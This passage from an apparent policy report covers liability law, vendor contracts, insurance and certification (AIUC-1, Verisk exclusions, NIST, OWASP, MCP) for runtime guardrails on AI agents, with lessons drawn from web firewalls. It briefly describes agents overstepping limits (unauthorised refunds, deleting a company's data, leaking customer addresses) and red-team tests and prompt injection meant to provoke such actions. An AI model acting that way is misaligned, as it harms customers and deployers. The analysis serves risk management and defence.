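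The ban on contracting out has the same limit. A company can't use a contract to reduce what it owes an injured person under the directive, so "as is" terms would not defeat a claim by the family with burst pipes. Businesses can still agree among themselves who ultimately bears the cost. For instance, a manufacturer can waive its right to recover compensation from a small software company. This may help guardrail start-ups sell to larger companies, but a tool vendor that agrees to the waiver pays for the start-up's defects as well as its own.

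### Provider and deployer in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act focuses more on preventing harm and fining violators than on compensating victims. It divides most duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and markets it or puts it to use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses one professionally. A retailer that buys a finished agent is a deployer, and one that builds its own is probably both. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer has to assign competent people to oversee it.

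A refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, and Axios reported in August 2026 that the main rules for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect. Regulators can already fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions. For now, the Act may require a retailer to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't require a cap on refunds.

This division of roles does not fit agents well. Srinivasan (2026) argues that both AB 316 and the AI Act assume a simple chain from developer to deployer to user, which leaves gaps when an agent acts at runtime in ways its designers did not anticipate. Guardrail vendors fall into another gap, because the maker of a trained detector is presumably its provider but is neither provider nor deployer of the agent it monitors.

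The two European laws are connected because, under the Product Liability Directive, a court will presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage that occurred. The recitals give the example of a product without the logging that the law requires. Once the high-risk rules apply, a missing log or control could therefore cause a company to lose a lawsuit as well as pay a fine.

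### What the contracts offer

A retailer usually has to rely on its contract to recover business losses, and the free guardrails offer almost no recourse. The MIT licence on Microsoft's toolkit excludes warranties and liability. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, Pipelock's free version and NVIDIA's OpenShell, also disclaims warranties.

Apache 2.0 also excludes liability, except where the law requires it, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts, or where a supplier has accepted it in writing. The licence makes users solely responsible for deciding whether the software is appropriate for them. Anyone who redistributes the software may charge for a warranty, but only on their own behalf. A consultant could therefore install Pipelock for a bank and guarantee the result, but that guarantee would not bind Pipelock's other contributors.

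Vendors of paid services usually cap their liability at about a year's fees. The table shows the most a retailer could recover under that cap, at the vendors' own prices, if an agent's mistake cost it $50,000 and the vendor was wholly at fault.

| Guardrail | A year's fees | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Free download | $0 | 0% |
| Pipelock, cheapest paid plan | $588 | 1% |
| OpenAI's Decisions API, a million checks a month | $2,400 | 5% |
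| Pipelock, most expensive listed plan | $11,988 | 24% |
| Ultra Security, a million actions a month | About $12,000 | 24% |

When a liability cap is tied to fees, labs that drive down the price of a check also reduce what a customer could recover if the check fails. The cap doesn't vary with the harm, so for the same fees a vendor has the same amount at stake whether its product guards $40 refunds or a hospital's records.

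Vendors have a fair reason for such caps. A company that earns $2,400 from a customer can't insure that customer's whole business, especially when the customer writes the rules and chooses the thresholds. A vendor with unlimited liability would have to charge far more or refuse risky customers. But with a cap this low, a vendor's main reason to reduce errors is its reputation, which customers can't easily judge while so few vendors publish test results.

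A large buyer can negotiate a higher cap or a promise about performance at a stated setting. Smaller buyers mostly have to accept the standard terms. The AI LEAD Act would help some of them by voiding terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to deployers, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill has not been enacted, and it might not cover a vendor whose product only applies written rules.

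### Buying a guardrail as proof of care

If the burgled customer sues for negligence, the retailer will want to show that it took reasonable care, and having bought a well-known guardrail looks like good evidence of that. Calo told Axios that negligence law can push companies towards stronger controls, as it has in computer security, which implies that courts will give companies some credit for having them. Some state lawmakers want to make that credit explicit, and MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills with safe harbours for companies that follow risk-management practices.

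Buying a guardrail proves little by itself. It may have been the wrong kind, as a prompt-injection detector would have been for PocketOS. It may have been set only to record problems, or its rules may have allowed everything. A careful plaintiff would ask for the settings, the test results and the list of actions that the product couldn't check. A retailer that had tested the guardrail on its own agent and fixed the problems it found would have a much stronger defence than one that had only bought it.

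A guardrail's log can also be used as evidence against its owner. If the log contains 40 earlier warnings that the agent was disclosing addresses, the retailer can hardly claim that the next disclosure was unforeseeable. It would still be poor advice to tell a client that it is safer without a log, as some lawyers may, because a court could treat the lack of any monitoring as careless, and the retailer would have no record to support it when it was in the right.

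This argument helps guardrail vendors, which can sell their products as legal protection, and large deployers, which have the resources to document how they use guardrails. It helps much less in Europe, because reasonable care is not a defence to a claim under the Product Liability Directive. Under the directive, a guardrail benefits a manufacturer only if it prevents the damage.

### Going without one as negligence

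The opposite argument is that good controls are now cheap or free, so a company that runs an agent without them is careless. The T.J. Hooper case of 1932 is a famous US precedent for this kind of reasoning. A tug owner lost a client's barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive the forecast. Most tug companies didn't supply radios then, but the appeals court still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

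The same judge, Learned Hand, later put the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability *P* of the harm times the size *L* of the loss, or *B* < *PL*. No precaution removes the whole risk, so *B* is best compared with the reduction in *PL* that the precaution would bring.

Suppose a guardrail would cost the retailer $3,000 a year, including staff time, and would cut the yearly chance of a serious leak from 2% to 1%. If a leak would cost customers $100,000, the guardrail prevents $1,000 of expected harm a year, so going without it is reasonable. If the loss would be $1 million, it prevents $10,000 a year, and going without it looks negligent. The guardrail's cost equals the expected harm it prevents when the loss would be $300,000.

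The result can change if the retailer has a cheaper precaution. Suppose it spends $500 to remove the agent's access to addresses it doesn't need, which cuts the chance of a leak to 0.2%. Even if a leak would cause $1 million of harm, a guardrail could then prevent at most $2,000 of expected harm, less than its price. A court that asked only whether the retailer had bought a guardrail would penalise the retailer for choosing the better solution.

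The tugboat case is also easier than most cases about agents, because everyone knew that a radio could receive a forecast. Test results for detectors, by contrast, vary widely on how many attacks they catch and how often they interrupt honest customers. Without good estimates of those rates, nobody can say how much a detector would have reduced *P*. The argument is strongest for simple controls with predictable effects, such as a delay before deletion or a cap on refunds, and weakest for a detector that nobody has tested on similar agents. Similarly, under European law, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

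If courts accepted this argument, injured people would gain, and so would guardrail vendors, whose products would become nearly compulsory. Small deployers would lose most. Labs might gain at first, because they could argue that the customer should have bought a guardrail, and AB 316 still lets them present evidence of someone else's fault. But a plaintiff could also use the argument against labs, by asking why the lab or tool vendor didn't build in a $3,000 control once for everyone if it would have prevented the harm. Lior expects that labs will often bear the main responsibility, and that companies whose hosting or deployment choices contributed to the harm will bear a share.

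Courts have yet to decide which of these companies owes a duty to a stranger whom an agent harms, and what guardrails a reasonable company would have installed. They must also decide how to divide responsibility for an unsafe default between the vendor that chose it and the customer that left it unchanged. Early cases may answer few of these questions, because companies often settle, and settlements set no precedent.

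## AIUC-1 and the insurance of AI agents

A retailer can recover little from a vendor whose contract caps liability at a year's fees, so it may turn to its own insurer. Most companies carry general liability insurance, which pays when the company injures people, damages their property or commits certain other wrongs against them. Many of these policies don't mention AI, and may cover the harm it causes because they don't exclude it. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and since 2026 they have had a simple way to end it.

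### Three optional exclusions

Verisk writes standard wording that US insurers can use in their policies. In January 2026 it issued three clauses that remove cover for harm arising out of generative AI. Each insurer can choose whether to add them.

| Clause | Type of cover | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
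| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" is the insurers' term for wrongs such as defamation and some invasions of privacy. If the retailer's agent gave a customer's address to a stranger, an insurer might cite CG 40 47 or CG 40 48. If a home assistant turned off the heating and the pipes burst, its maker's insurer might cite CG 40 47 or CG 35 08. The definition of generative AI quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any system that learns from data and can create content such as text or code, which includes every agent built on a language model.

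The exclusions probably matter less to buyers of guardrails than they appear to. General liability insurance seldom pays for a $5,000 refund to a fraudster, because nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. Standard policies also usually don't count data as property, so they probably wouldn't have covered PocketOS's lost bookings even without the exclusions. Companies insure against such losses, if at all, through cyber insurance, crime insurance or "errors and omissions" insurance, which covers professional mistakes. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced a much broader exclusion for errors and omissions policies and for policies that protect directors. It bars claims over any use of AI "by any person or entity", so Berkley could presumably refuse a claim because a supplier had used AI.

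Nobody seems to know how many insurers have adopted Verisk's clauses. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, didn't know how many insurers had gone on to use them. A co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that insures companies against AI liability, predicted that 95% would use them immediately, but Testudo's sales depend on insurers adopting them. McMullin also expects rapid adoption, though she thinks some insurers will leave the clauses out to keep their policies attractive, or will cover AI for an extra premium.

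Some insurers, including Munich Re and Armilla, already sell explicit cover for AI risks. Recamara (2026), in *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*, reports that the insurer CFC extended its explicit AI cover to intellectual property in September. Testudo's policy covers financial loss from AI errors and accidental disclosure of data. It suits a retailer that buys a finished chatbot, but Testudo won't yet insure companies that customise a model to build their own. Testudo also promises not to conduct invasive audits, so a retailer could buy this cover without proving that its guardrails work. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), by contrast, makes an audit the way to get insured.

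### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was Anthropic's first product hire. The company raised another $40 million in 2026, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026). Its standard, AIUC-1, covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. Many people compare it to SOC 2, the accountants' report that software companies show customers as evidence of good security.

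AIUC included the July 2026 text of AIUC-1 in its *Response to Consultation*, a filing with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC-1 has 51 active requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Each requirement lists controls that a company "should" have and others that it "may" add. The table shows where AIUC-1 covers the main kinds of runtime guardrail.

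| Control | Requirement | Status in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only approved tools and check the arguments | D003 | Should |
| Cap transactions and the rate of tool calls | D003 | Should |
| Log tool calls | D003 | Should |
| Filter incoming text before the model reads it | B005 | Should |
| Limit which services and MCP servers the agent can reach | B006 | Should |
| Check each call against a written policy before it runs | B006 | May |
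| Run the agent's code in a sandbox | B006 | May |
| Require a person's approval for sensitive actions | D003 | May |

AIUC gives an example close to the kettle refund, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The company must show the auditor its tool permissions, transaction limits and records of tool calls. It can add human approval as a supplementary control. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its job. The final report records what the tester found, what the company fixed and which risks remain.

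AIUC-1 requires outside testers, but a company could meet all of these requirements without buying an outside guardrail. It could write the refund cap into the refund tool, use the filter that came with its cloud service, or install a proxy such as Pipelock. AIUC-1 also does not require measuring which actions bypass a control, as the guardscope study did, so a company might pass the tool-call tests even though its agent could still write files unchecked.

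Guardrail vendors can still benefit, because many companies would rather buy a control than build one. Aguardic, for example, advertises its software as a way to meet the tool-call requirement, with lists of approved tools and limits on their arguments. It leaves each customer the difficult job of deciding which kinds of harm matter for its own product.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. It added controls for MCP and agent identity in April 2026, and for coding agents in July. Frequent revision makes sense because the technology changes so fast, but buyers have to check which version a certificate refers to.

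The July text includes some precautions that were missing at PocketOS. It suggests giving each tool access only to the credentials it needs, though this applies to credentials that users supply for connected services, not to a token forgotten in a file. It also recommends limiting the agent to approved services, which would have blocked the deletion if Railway was not on the list. But the certificate covers the agent, so it would not have given Railway a reason to delay deletions or PocketOS a reason to keep an outside backup.

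### From scoping to a certificate

An audit typically takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC accredited. The company seeking certification first chooses which agents to submit. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's policies and controls, then help fix them. AIUC next tests the agents with simulated attacks and other difficult situations, and the outside auditor reviews the evidence. AIUC makes the final decision and issues the certificate.

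The certificate lasts 12 months, but it stays valid only if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. This is an advantage over a yearly audit because a new model or tool can suddenly change an agent's behaviour. However, an agent could still change the day after a test and run for almost three months before the next one.

Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, holds an AIUC-1 certificate. Fieldguide (2026), whose agents help auditors, announced one in May. In August, KPMG (2026) announced the first for a Big Four accounting firm. KPMG's certificate covers one platform, aIQ Capture, which went through more than 900 technical tests. ElevenLabs, whose voice agents answer customers' calls, went through more than 5,000. These totals are not much use without the number and severity of the failures, which a retailer choosing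 an agent should ask to see. The variety of the tests also matters, since 5,000 variations on one attack could be less informative than 900 different attacks.

The retailer should also ask what the auditor examined. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to certify, including which tools and data. A certificate for an agent that looks up orders would give the retailer little information about the same agent with a refund tool. AIUC itself advises banks that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a bank has configured the product properly.

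### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026, ElevenLabs became the first company to get insurance based on an AIUC-1 certificate. The policy covers its voice agents' actions when customers use them, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes two insured risks: data leaks and financial loss from hallucinations, which are false statements by the model.

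The insured company is therefore the tool vendor, not the lab that trained the underlying model or the retailer that uses the agent. Established insurers back the policy, but InsurTech Insights calls them only "leading insurers" and doesn't give the premium, exclusions or maximum payment. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* says AIUC's insurance runs through Lloyd's of London, a market where insurers share risks. If so, AIUC may arrange policies for a fee or commission while other companies pay most or all of the claims.

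Suppose the retailer's ElevenLabs phone agent wrongly tells 200 callers that they can return a kettle after two years. The retailer honours the promise at $50 each and loses $10,000. The policy seems to be written for this kind of loss, but liability insurance normally pays only what the insured company legally owes. If ElevenLabs' contract with the retailer capped damages at $3,000, the insurer would probably owe no more than that, and the retailer would bear the other $7,000.

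The policy would help the retailer more if ElevenLabs used it to offer a higher cap, or if the insurers covered customers directly. AIUC says it offers liability cover for vendors and their customers, and ElevenLabs co-founder Mati Staniszewski described the cover as something its partners receive. A retailer should ask for its own contract to state that it is covered and the maximum payment. ElevenLabs' customers run more than three million voice agents, so a maximum that seems generous for one customer could be far too small if many claimed in the same year.

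### How insurance could lead to better controls

An insurer that pays for agents' mistakes has a reason to demand controls that prevent them. Vendors don't always have the same reason, because their contracts leave much of the loss with customers.

Suppose a vendor's agents cause customers $400,000 of losses a year, and a new guardrail costing $50,000 would prevent a quarter of them. The guardrail would save $100,000, so it is worth buying for the vendor and customers together. Whether the vendor buys it depends on who pays for the losses and how the insurer sets the premium.

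| Arrangement | What the vendor saves by adding the guardrail | Is it worth $50,000 to the vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance; the vendor pays 10% of losses | $10,000 | No |
| An insurer pays all losses and charges every vendor the same | $0 | No |
| An insurer pays all losses and lowers the premium to match | $100,000 | Yes |
| An insurer refuses to cover vendors without the guardrail | Its insurance | Yes, if being insured is worth more than $50,000 |

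The second row shows the danger in insuring agents. A vendor that pays the same premium whatever it does may take less care than an uninsured vendor, which pays a tenth of the losses itself. Insurers can reduce this problem with a deductible, which makes the vendor pay the first part of each loss, but the main benefit depends on premiums or conditions that reflect the vendor's controls.

AIUC says it ties the cost and availability of insurance directly to audit results, with better terms for safer systems, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025). Neely argues that an underwriter's price will discipline companies faster than any framework document could. But AIUC made its statement seven months before the ElevenLabs policy, so the statement describes a plan rather than experience with claims.

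Convincing evidence would be a published list of discounts for particular controls, or claims data for similar agents with and without those controls. Insurers can't have much of this claims data yet, because the first policy is only ten months old and the accidents that matter most are rare. An insurer that has seen two large claims can't tell whether a detector lowered the risk by 10% or by 50%, so for now underwriters must rely mostly on tests and judgement.

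Lawsuit counts don't fill the gap. Carrier Management cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that found a 978% rise in AI-related lawsuits from 2021 to 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases and copyright claims 11.2%, and a runtime guardrail would do little about most disputes over how a company built its model. The figures also don't show how much the cases cost.

In its filing, AIUC asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage common categories for AI incidents and near misses, including the cause, the consequence and the control that limited the loss. If companies shared such records, insurers would have better data and could eventually compare a refund cap with a detector on the basis of real incidents, which should also benefit guardrail vendors with good products.

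Insurers also worry about many customers having the same accident at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the accidents are independent, it will rarely see more than 20 claims in a year, so it can hold enough money to pay them. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and a single flaw would cause all their losses at once, the expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. Few insurers could accept that risk, which may be one reason they want exclusions.

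This gives insurers a reason to favour controls that fail independently of the model, such as a written cap on refunds. But if all 1,000 companies installed the same proxy, a bug in it could affect them all too.

### Who checks AIUC

Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. He compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too high. He also cites the security specialist Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step.

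AIUC also helps each company close its gaps before testing it, so AIUC's staff could be reluctant to fail a system they had just helped repair. Under the standard, companies are to appoint "expert third parties" to test tool calls every quarter. AIUC provides this service under its current certification model, so a stricter standard can mean more work for AIUC.

The outside auditor is a partial safeguard, since it reviews the evidence separately. But AIUC accredits the auditors, and the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. BSI, the British standards organisation, now audits companies against AIUC-1, and the accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation. More competition might lower prices, but Zeltser warns that auditors competing for repeat business have already damaged confidence in SOC 2 reports by promising fast and easy results.

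AIUC's founders reply that the insurance corrects the incentive, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This would be a strong answer if AIUC paid a meaningful share of the claims. Unlike a credit-rating agency, which lost nothing directly when a bond it had rated highly went bad, an insurer that certified a dangerous agent would have to pay for the accidents. If AIUC only earns a commission, the unnamed insurers would lose the money and AIUC would lose future business. Those insurers would then be the ones with a reason to check AIUC's work, and customers would need to know whether they do. AIUC could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the share of each loss it bears.

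The reply is more convincing for frequent, small losses than for rare, large ones. If certified agents kept issuing refunds by mistake, the claims would expose a weak test within months. A flaw that causes one catastrophe in ten years might not show up until AIUC had sold thousands of certificates.

AIUC acknowledges part of the problem in its filing, where it discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on too few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". It also says that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement. In October 2026 it partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2. According to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the two describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from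 AI systems and agents. The partnership could answer the objection about accreditation if the AICPA gains real power over who may audit and how. It would do less about AIUC's testing and insurance unless somebody else also ran the tests.

### NIST, OWASP, ISO and MCP

Companies can also follow public or non-profit guidance, which involves less commercial conflict of interest but usually leaves them to choose and test their own controls.

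| Source | What it covers | Proof of compliance | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation finds and manages AI risks | No certificate | Either a safer product or an outside control |
| OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Common security risks of agents | No certificate | Either |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Certificate from an accredited body | Either |
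| MCP specification | How agents and tools communicate | No certificate needed | Mostly safer tools and harnesses |
| AIUC-1 | The controls and behaviour of particular agents | AIUC's certificate | Either, with outside testing |

NIST, the US government's standards agency, publishes its framework as voluntary guidance. In 2025 it released a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, and its initiative on standards for agents might eventually produce more specific advice. Because NIST doesn't need to sell certificates, it is probably the best placed of these bodies to define common tests that rival auditors and guardrail vendors could all use.

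OWASP, a non-profit for software security, lists ten risks for AI agents, such as attackers redirecting an agent's goals or misusing its tools. The list can help a retailer that doesn't know where to start, but a vendor that advertises protection against all ten risks may not have passed a test for any of them.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. An auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibility, assessed its risks and followed its own procedures. A company could do all of that and still run a refund agent with a badly written cap. Zeltser recommends looking for both certificates, since AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management around it. That is reasonable for a bank, but a start-up may not be able to afford two audits. For a refund agent, the tests of the agent itself are probably more useful.

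The MCP specification deals more directly with implementation. Its 2025 versions required tool servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, and recommended that the software on the agent's side ask the user before sensitive operations. The protocol can't force tool vendors and harness makers to comply, so a retailer may still want a proxy between its agent and any server the retailer doesn't trust.

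A 2026 update to MCP also removed the requirement that servers keep track of a session from one request to the next. As a result, a proxy that keeps a running total of refunds can't rely on a session to link them. Enterprise AI World's *The Agentic AI Foundation Updates Core Features of the Model Context Protocol* describes the change as a way to simplify large deployments.

None of these documents requires an outside guardrail. A company can therefore fix its product instead, which is often better, but a careless company can also claim to follow the guidance with controls that nobody outside has tested. The payment-card industry was more specific about web applications and named a firewall in its security rules.

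## Web application firewalls and the incentive to build safety in

A web application firewall sits between a website and its visitors and inspects each request before the site's code handles it. Companies buy one to stop attacks such as SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a form and badly written code runs them. Companies can also prevent SQL injection by fixing the code, so website owners have been choosing between an outside control and a safer product for about 20 years. Their experience is the nearest precedent for AI agents.

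### What the card industry required

American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security rules for businesses that handle card data. From 30 June 2008, the council's requirement 6.6 required companies to protect their public web applications by either having specialists review the code for common flaws or installing a firewall in front of the application.

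The first option soon became easier. That April the PCI Security Standards Council divided it into four alternatives, according to *PCI SSC Issues Information Supplements*. By October a company could use automated scanning tools, or its own staff if they were separate from the developers. The council's *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) says that using both options is ideal but may be too expensive and complex. It adds that a company with a firewall still needs secure development, which was a separate requirement. It also says a good review can protect a site at least as well as a firewall if the company fixes the flaws before launch.

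Many companies evidently hoped that a firewall would make secure coding unnecessary. SC Media's *Good web application security requires multiple approaches* recalls "considerable confusion" on this point in 2008. Ivan Ristic, who created the free firewall ModSecurity and made his living from firewalls, expected most companies to choose a firewall because code review was slow and expensive. In *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls?*, Ristic (2008) worried that they would buy one as "the less ugly choice" and then not use it.

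The choice ended on 31 March 2025. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How should PCI DSS v4.x requirements noted as superseded by another requirement* explains that companies now need an automated control that detects and prevents web attacks, and that a review no longer counts as a substitute. An unofficial copy of the new text on WithPCI requires the control to be running, up to date and keeping logs. The control must also either block attacks or raise alerts that staff investigate immediately, which partly addresses Ristic's worry. The industry still requires secure development as a separate duty alongside the control.

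### Sales, breaches and the code behind the firewall

The rule almost certainly helped to sell firewalls, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Ristic attributed rising sales partly to it. Imperva's *Form 10-K* for 2011 reports that the firewall maker's revenue grew 41% to $78.3 million, though that total includes its database and file products. Imperva told investors that a substantial portion of its revenue came from customers' need to comply with rules, that many bought its web products for the card standard, and that looser rules could hurt sales. But a network operator on the NANOG mailing list (2010) guessed that perhaps 20% of companies used a firewall to meet the requirement, and a vendor's employee disagreed.

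Most evidence on breaches concerns the whole card standard, so it can't isolate the firewall's effect. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) found that none of the victims in the nearly 300 card breaches the company investigated between 2010 and 2016 had been fully compliant at the time. Over roughly the same period, the share of companies that fully passed Verizon's assessments rose from 11% to 55%, so the absence of compliant victims is unlikely to be chance. But investigators look for a failed control after a breach and will usually find one. Vijayan (2015) reports that the council argued a fully compliant company can't be breached, which makes the standard's effectiveness impossible to disprove.

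Imperva's *New study finds PCI DSS compliant companies suffer fewer data breaches* (2011) describes a survey of 670 practitioners. Most compliant companies reported few or no breaches, yet most respondents didn't think PCI DSS had improved data security. Imperva paid for the survey, and careful companies are probably more likely both to comply and to avoid breaches.

Attackers can also get in through the firewall itself. In 2019 an attacker stole data on about 106 million people from the bank Capital One through a misconfigured firewall. Krebs on Security (2019) explains that the attacker made the firewall run requests that obtained its temporary cloud credentials. The firewall had permission to list and read every file in the bank's cloud storage, far more access than it needed to inspect traffic. Amazon, which hosted the data, distanced itself from responsibility for the flaw, according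 to CIO Dive. A retailer that puts a proxy in front of its agents should give the proxy as little access as it would give an agent.

The best evidence on whether firewalls made developers careless comes from WhiteHat Security's *Website Security Statistics Report* (2013). WhiteHat, which sells website testing, asked 76 customers about their practices and compared the answers with the flaws it had found in their sites. Each row of the table compares organisations that gave a particular answer with the rest.

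| Organisation's answer | Share of organisations | Serious flaws | Time to fix | Share of flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains programmers in security | 57% | 40% fewer | 59% faster | 12% lower |
| Uses a shared library of security code | 53% | 64% more | 27% slower | 9% higher |
| Analyses code automatically | 39% | 15% more | 26% slower | 4% lower |
| Has a web application firewall | 55% | 11% more | 8% slower | 7% lower |
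| Has had a breach through a web application | 23% | 51% fewer | 18% faster | 4% higher |

The firewall row is consistent with firewalls leading companies to neglect their code, but it is weak evidence for this. The same reasoning would imply that automatic code analysis makes code worse and that being hacked makes it better. A breach could improve code by frightening managers into fixing things, but the code analysis result probably arises because companies with bad code buy more tools. WhiteHat suggests this explanation, along with overconfidence and misuse. With only about 42 firewall owners in the sample, the 11% difference could also be chance.

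Web code seems to have improved while firewalls spread. WhiteHat found an average of 230 serious flaws per site in 2010 and 56 in 2012, although some customers had switched to less thorough tests and its early customers may have submitted their worst sites first. So firewalls didn't stop developers from improving their code, but nobody knows whether it would have improved faster without them.

WhiteHat's customers named compliance as their main reason both for fixing flaws and for leaving them unfixed. WhiteHat explains that money spent on satisfying an auditor often leaves nothing for more effective work. A fixed budget is enough to cause this, even if no one feels safer behind a firewall. A small company buying guardrails to pass an audit could easily have the same problem.

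### Cover while a flaw is fixed

The best argument for a firewall is speed. WhiteHat's customers fixed only 61% of serious flaws, and took 193 days on average to fix one. A virtual patch, which is a firewall rule that blocks attacks on one known flaw, can be ready much sooner. OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* lists reasons a code fix may be delayed, such as busy developers or software that belongs to another company. It also notes that different teams can work on the virtual patch and the code fix at the same time.

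This argument is even stronger for agents. If the retailer finds that a certain phrase in a customer's message makes its agent pay refunds, it can't retrain the lab's model, but it can block the phrase or lower the refund cap the same afternoon. The danger is that the temporary rule becomes permanent. F5, which sells a firewall, concedes that a virtual patch leaves the underlying flaw in place and that attackers may get around incomplete rules.

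Many organisations got little protection from their web application firewalls. *The State of Web Application Firewalls*, a Ponemon survey of 595 people responsible for firewalls, found that only 22% of their organisations' firewalls both detected and blocked attacks, and 65% of respondents said attacks got past the firewall sometimes or frequently. The average organisation spent $419,100 on the product and $200,500 on staff, who put in 45 hours a week responding to alerts and 16 writing rules. Cequence Security, which sponsored the survey, sells application security and benefits from dissatisfaction with existing firewalls. Still, a firewall that only raises alerts, and needs more than one full-time employee to watch it, is much like a detector that a retailer has left in "Detect" mode.

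The comparison between websites and agents is also limited, because developers can fix SQL injection by keeping instructions and data strictly apart, but a language model has no such separation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated in the same way, according to ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025). The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises relying more on fixed, non-AI safeguards that constrain what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model. Some control outside the model is thus part of the repair for agents, rather than a stopgap until the repair, as it could be for websites. It remains an open question whether the lab, the tool vendor or the deployer should supply that control.

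### Who should pay for a precaution

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. This is the reasoning behind putting losses on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost.

Suppose the retailer's agent has a 4% chance each year of causing a serious accident. The lab could build in a fix for $5,000 a year per deployment, or the retailer could buy a guardrail for $12,000 a year. Either one alone cuts the risk to a quarter, or 1%. If their failures are independent, using both cuts it to a sixteenth, or 0.25%. If an accident would cost $1 million, the yearly totals are as follows.

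| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Yearly risk | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Guardrail only | $12,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $22,000 |
| Both | $17,000 | 0.25% | $2,500 | $19,500 |
| Built-in fix only | $5,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $15,000 |

The fix alone is the cheapest option. But if the contract leaves the whole loss with the retailer, the lab saves nothing by building the fix, and the retailer can't build it. The retailer can only buy the guardrail, which makes sense for the retailer but costs $7,000 more in total than the fix would.

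Ross Anderson, a computer scientist, described the same problem in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). When a customer disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine, American banks had to prove the customer was wrong, while British banks could usually leave the loss with the customer. The American banks suffered less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they paid for the losses and could fix the machines.

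The retailer could in principle pay the lab for the fix. It would then need no guardrail, so it should be willing to pay up to $12,000 more for the safer model, and the lab needs only $5,000. But the retailer can't see whether the fix works. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed how this problem can ruin a market. Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling.

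If the retailer thinks there is an even chance that the lab's fix is real, it will still buy the guardrail. Its expected loss is then halfway between $10,000 and $2,500, or $6,250, and its total cost is $18,250 instead of $22,000. The lab's claim is therefore worth $3,750 to the retailer, which is less than the fix costs. An honest lab would lose money on the fix, and a dishonest lab could charge $3,750 without making it. Published test results from an outsider would protect customers from bad products and also let a lab charge for a good one.

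### When both are worth having

Once the fix is in place, adding the guardrail cuts the risk of an accident from 1% to 0.25%. That is a reduction of 0.75 percentage points, so the guardrail is worth $12,000 only if an accident would cost more than $1.6 million. A retailer whose agent can only issue small refunds would lose far less than that, while a hospital or a bank may lose much more.

This threshold holds only if the two controls fail independently. If the guardrail is also a language model, it may misread the same messages as the agent, which would quickly raise the threshold.

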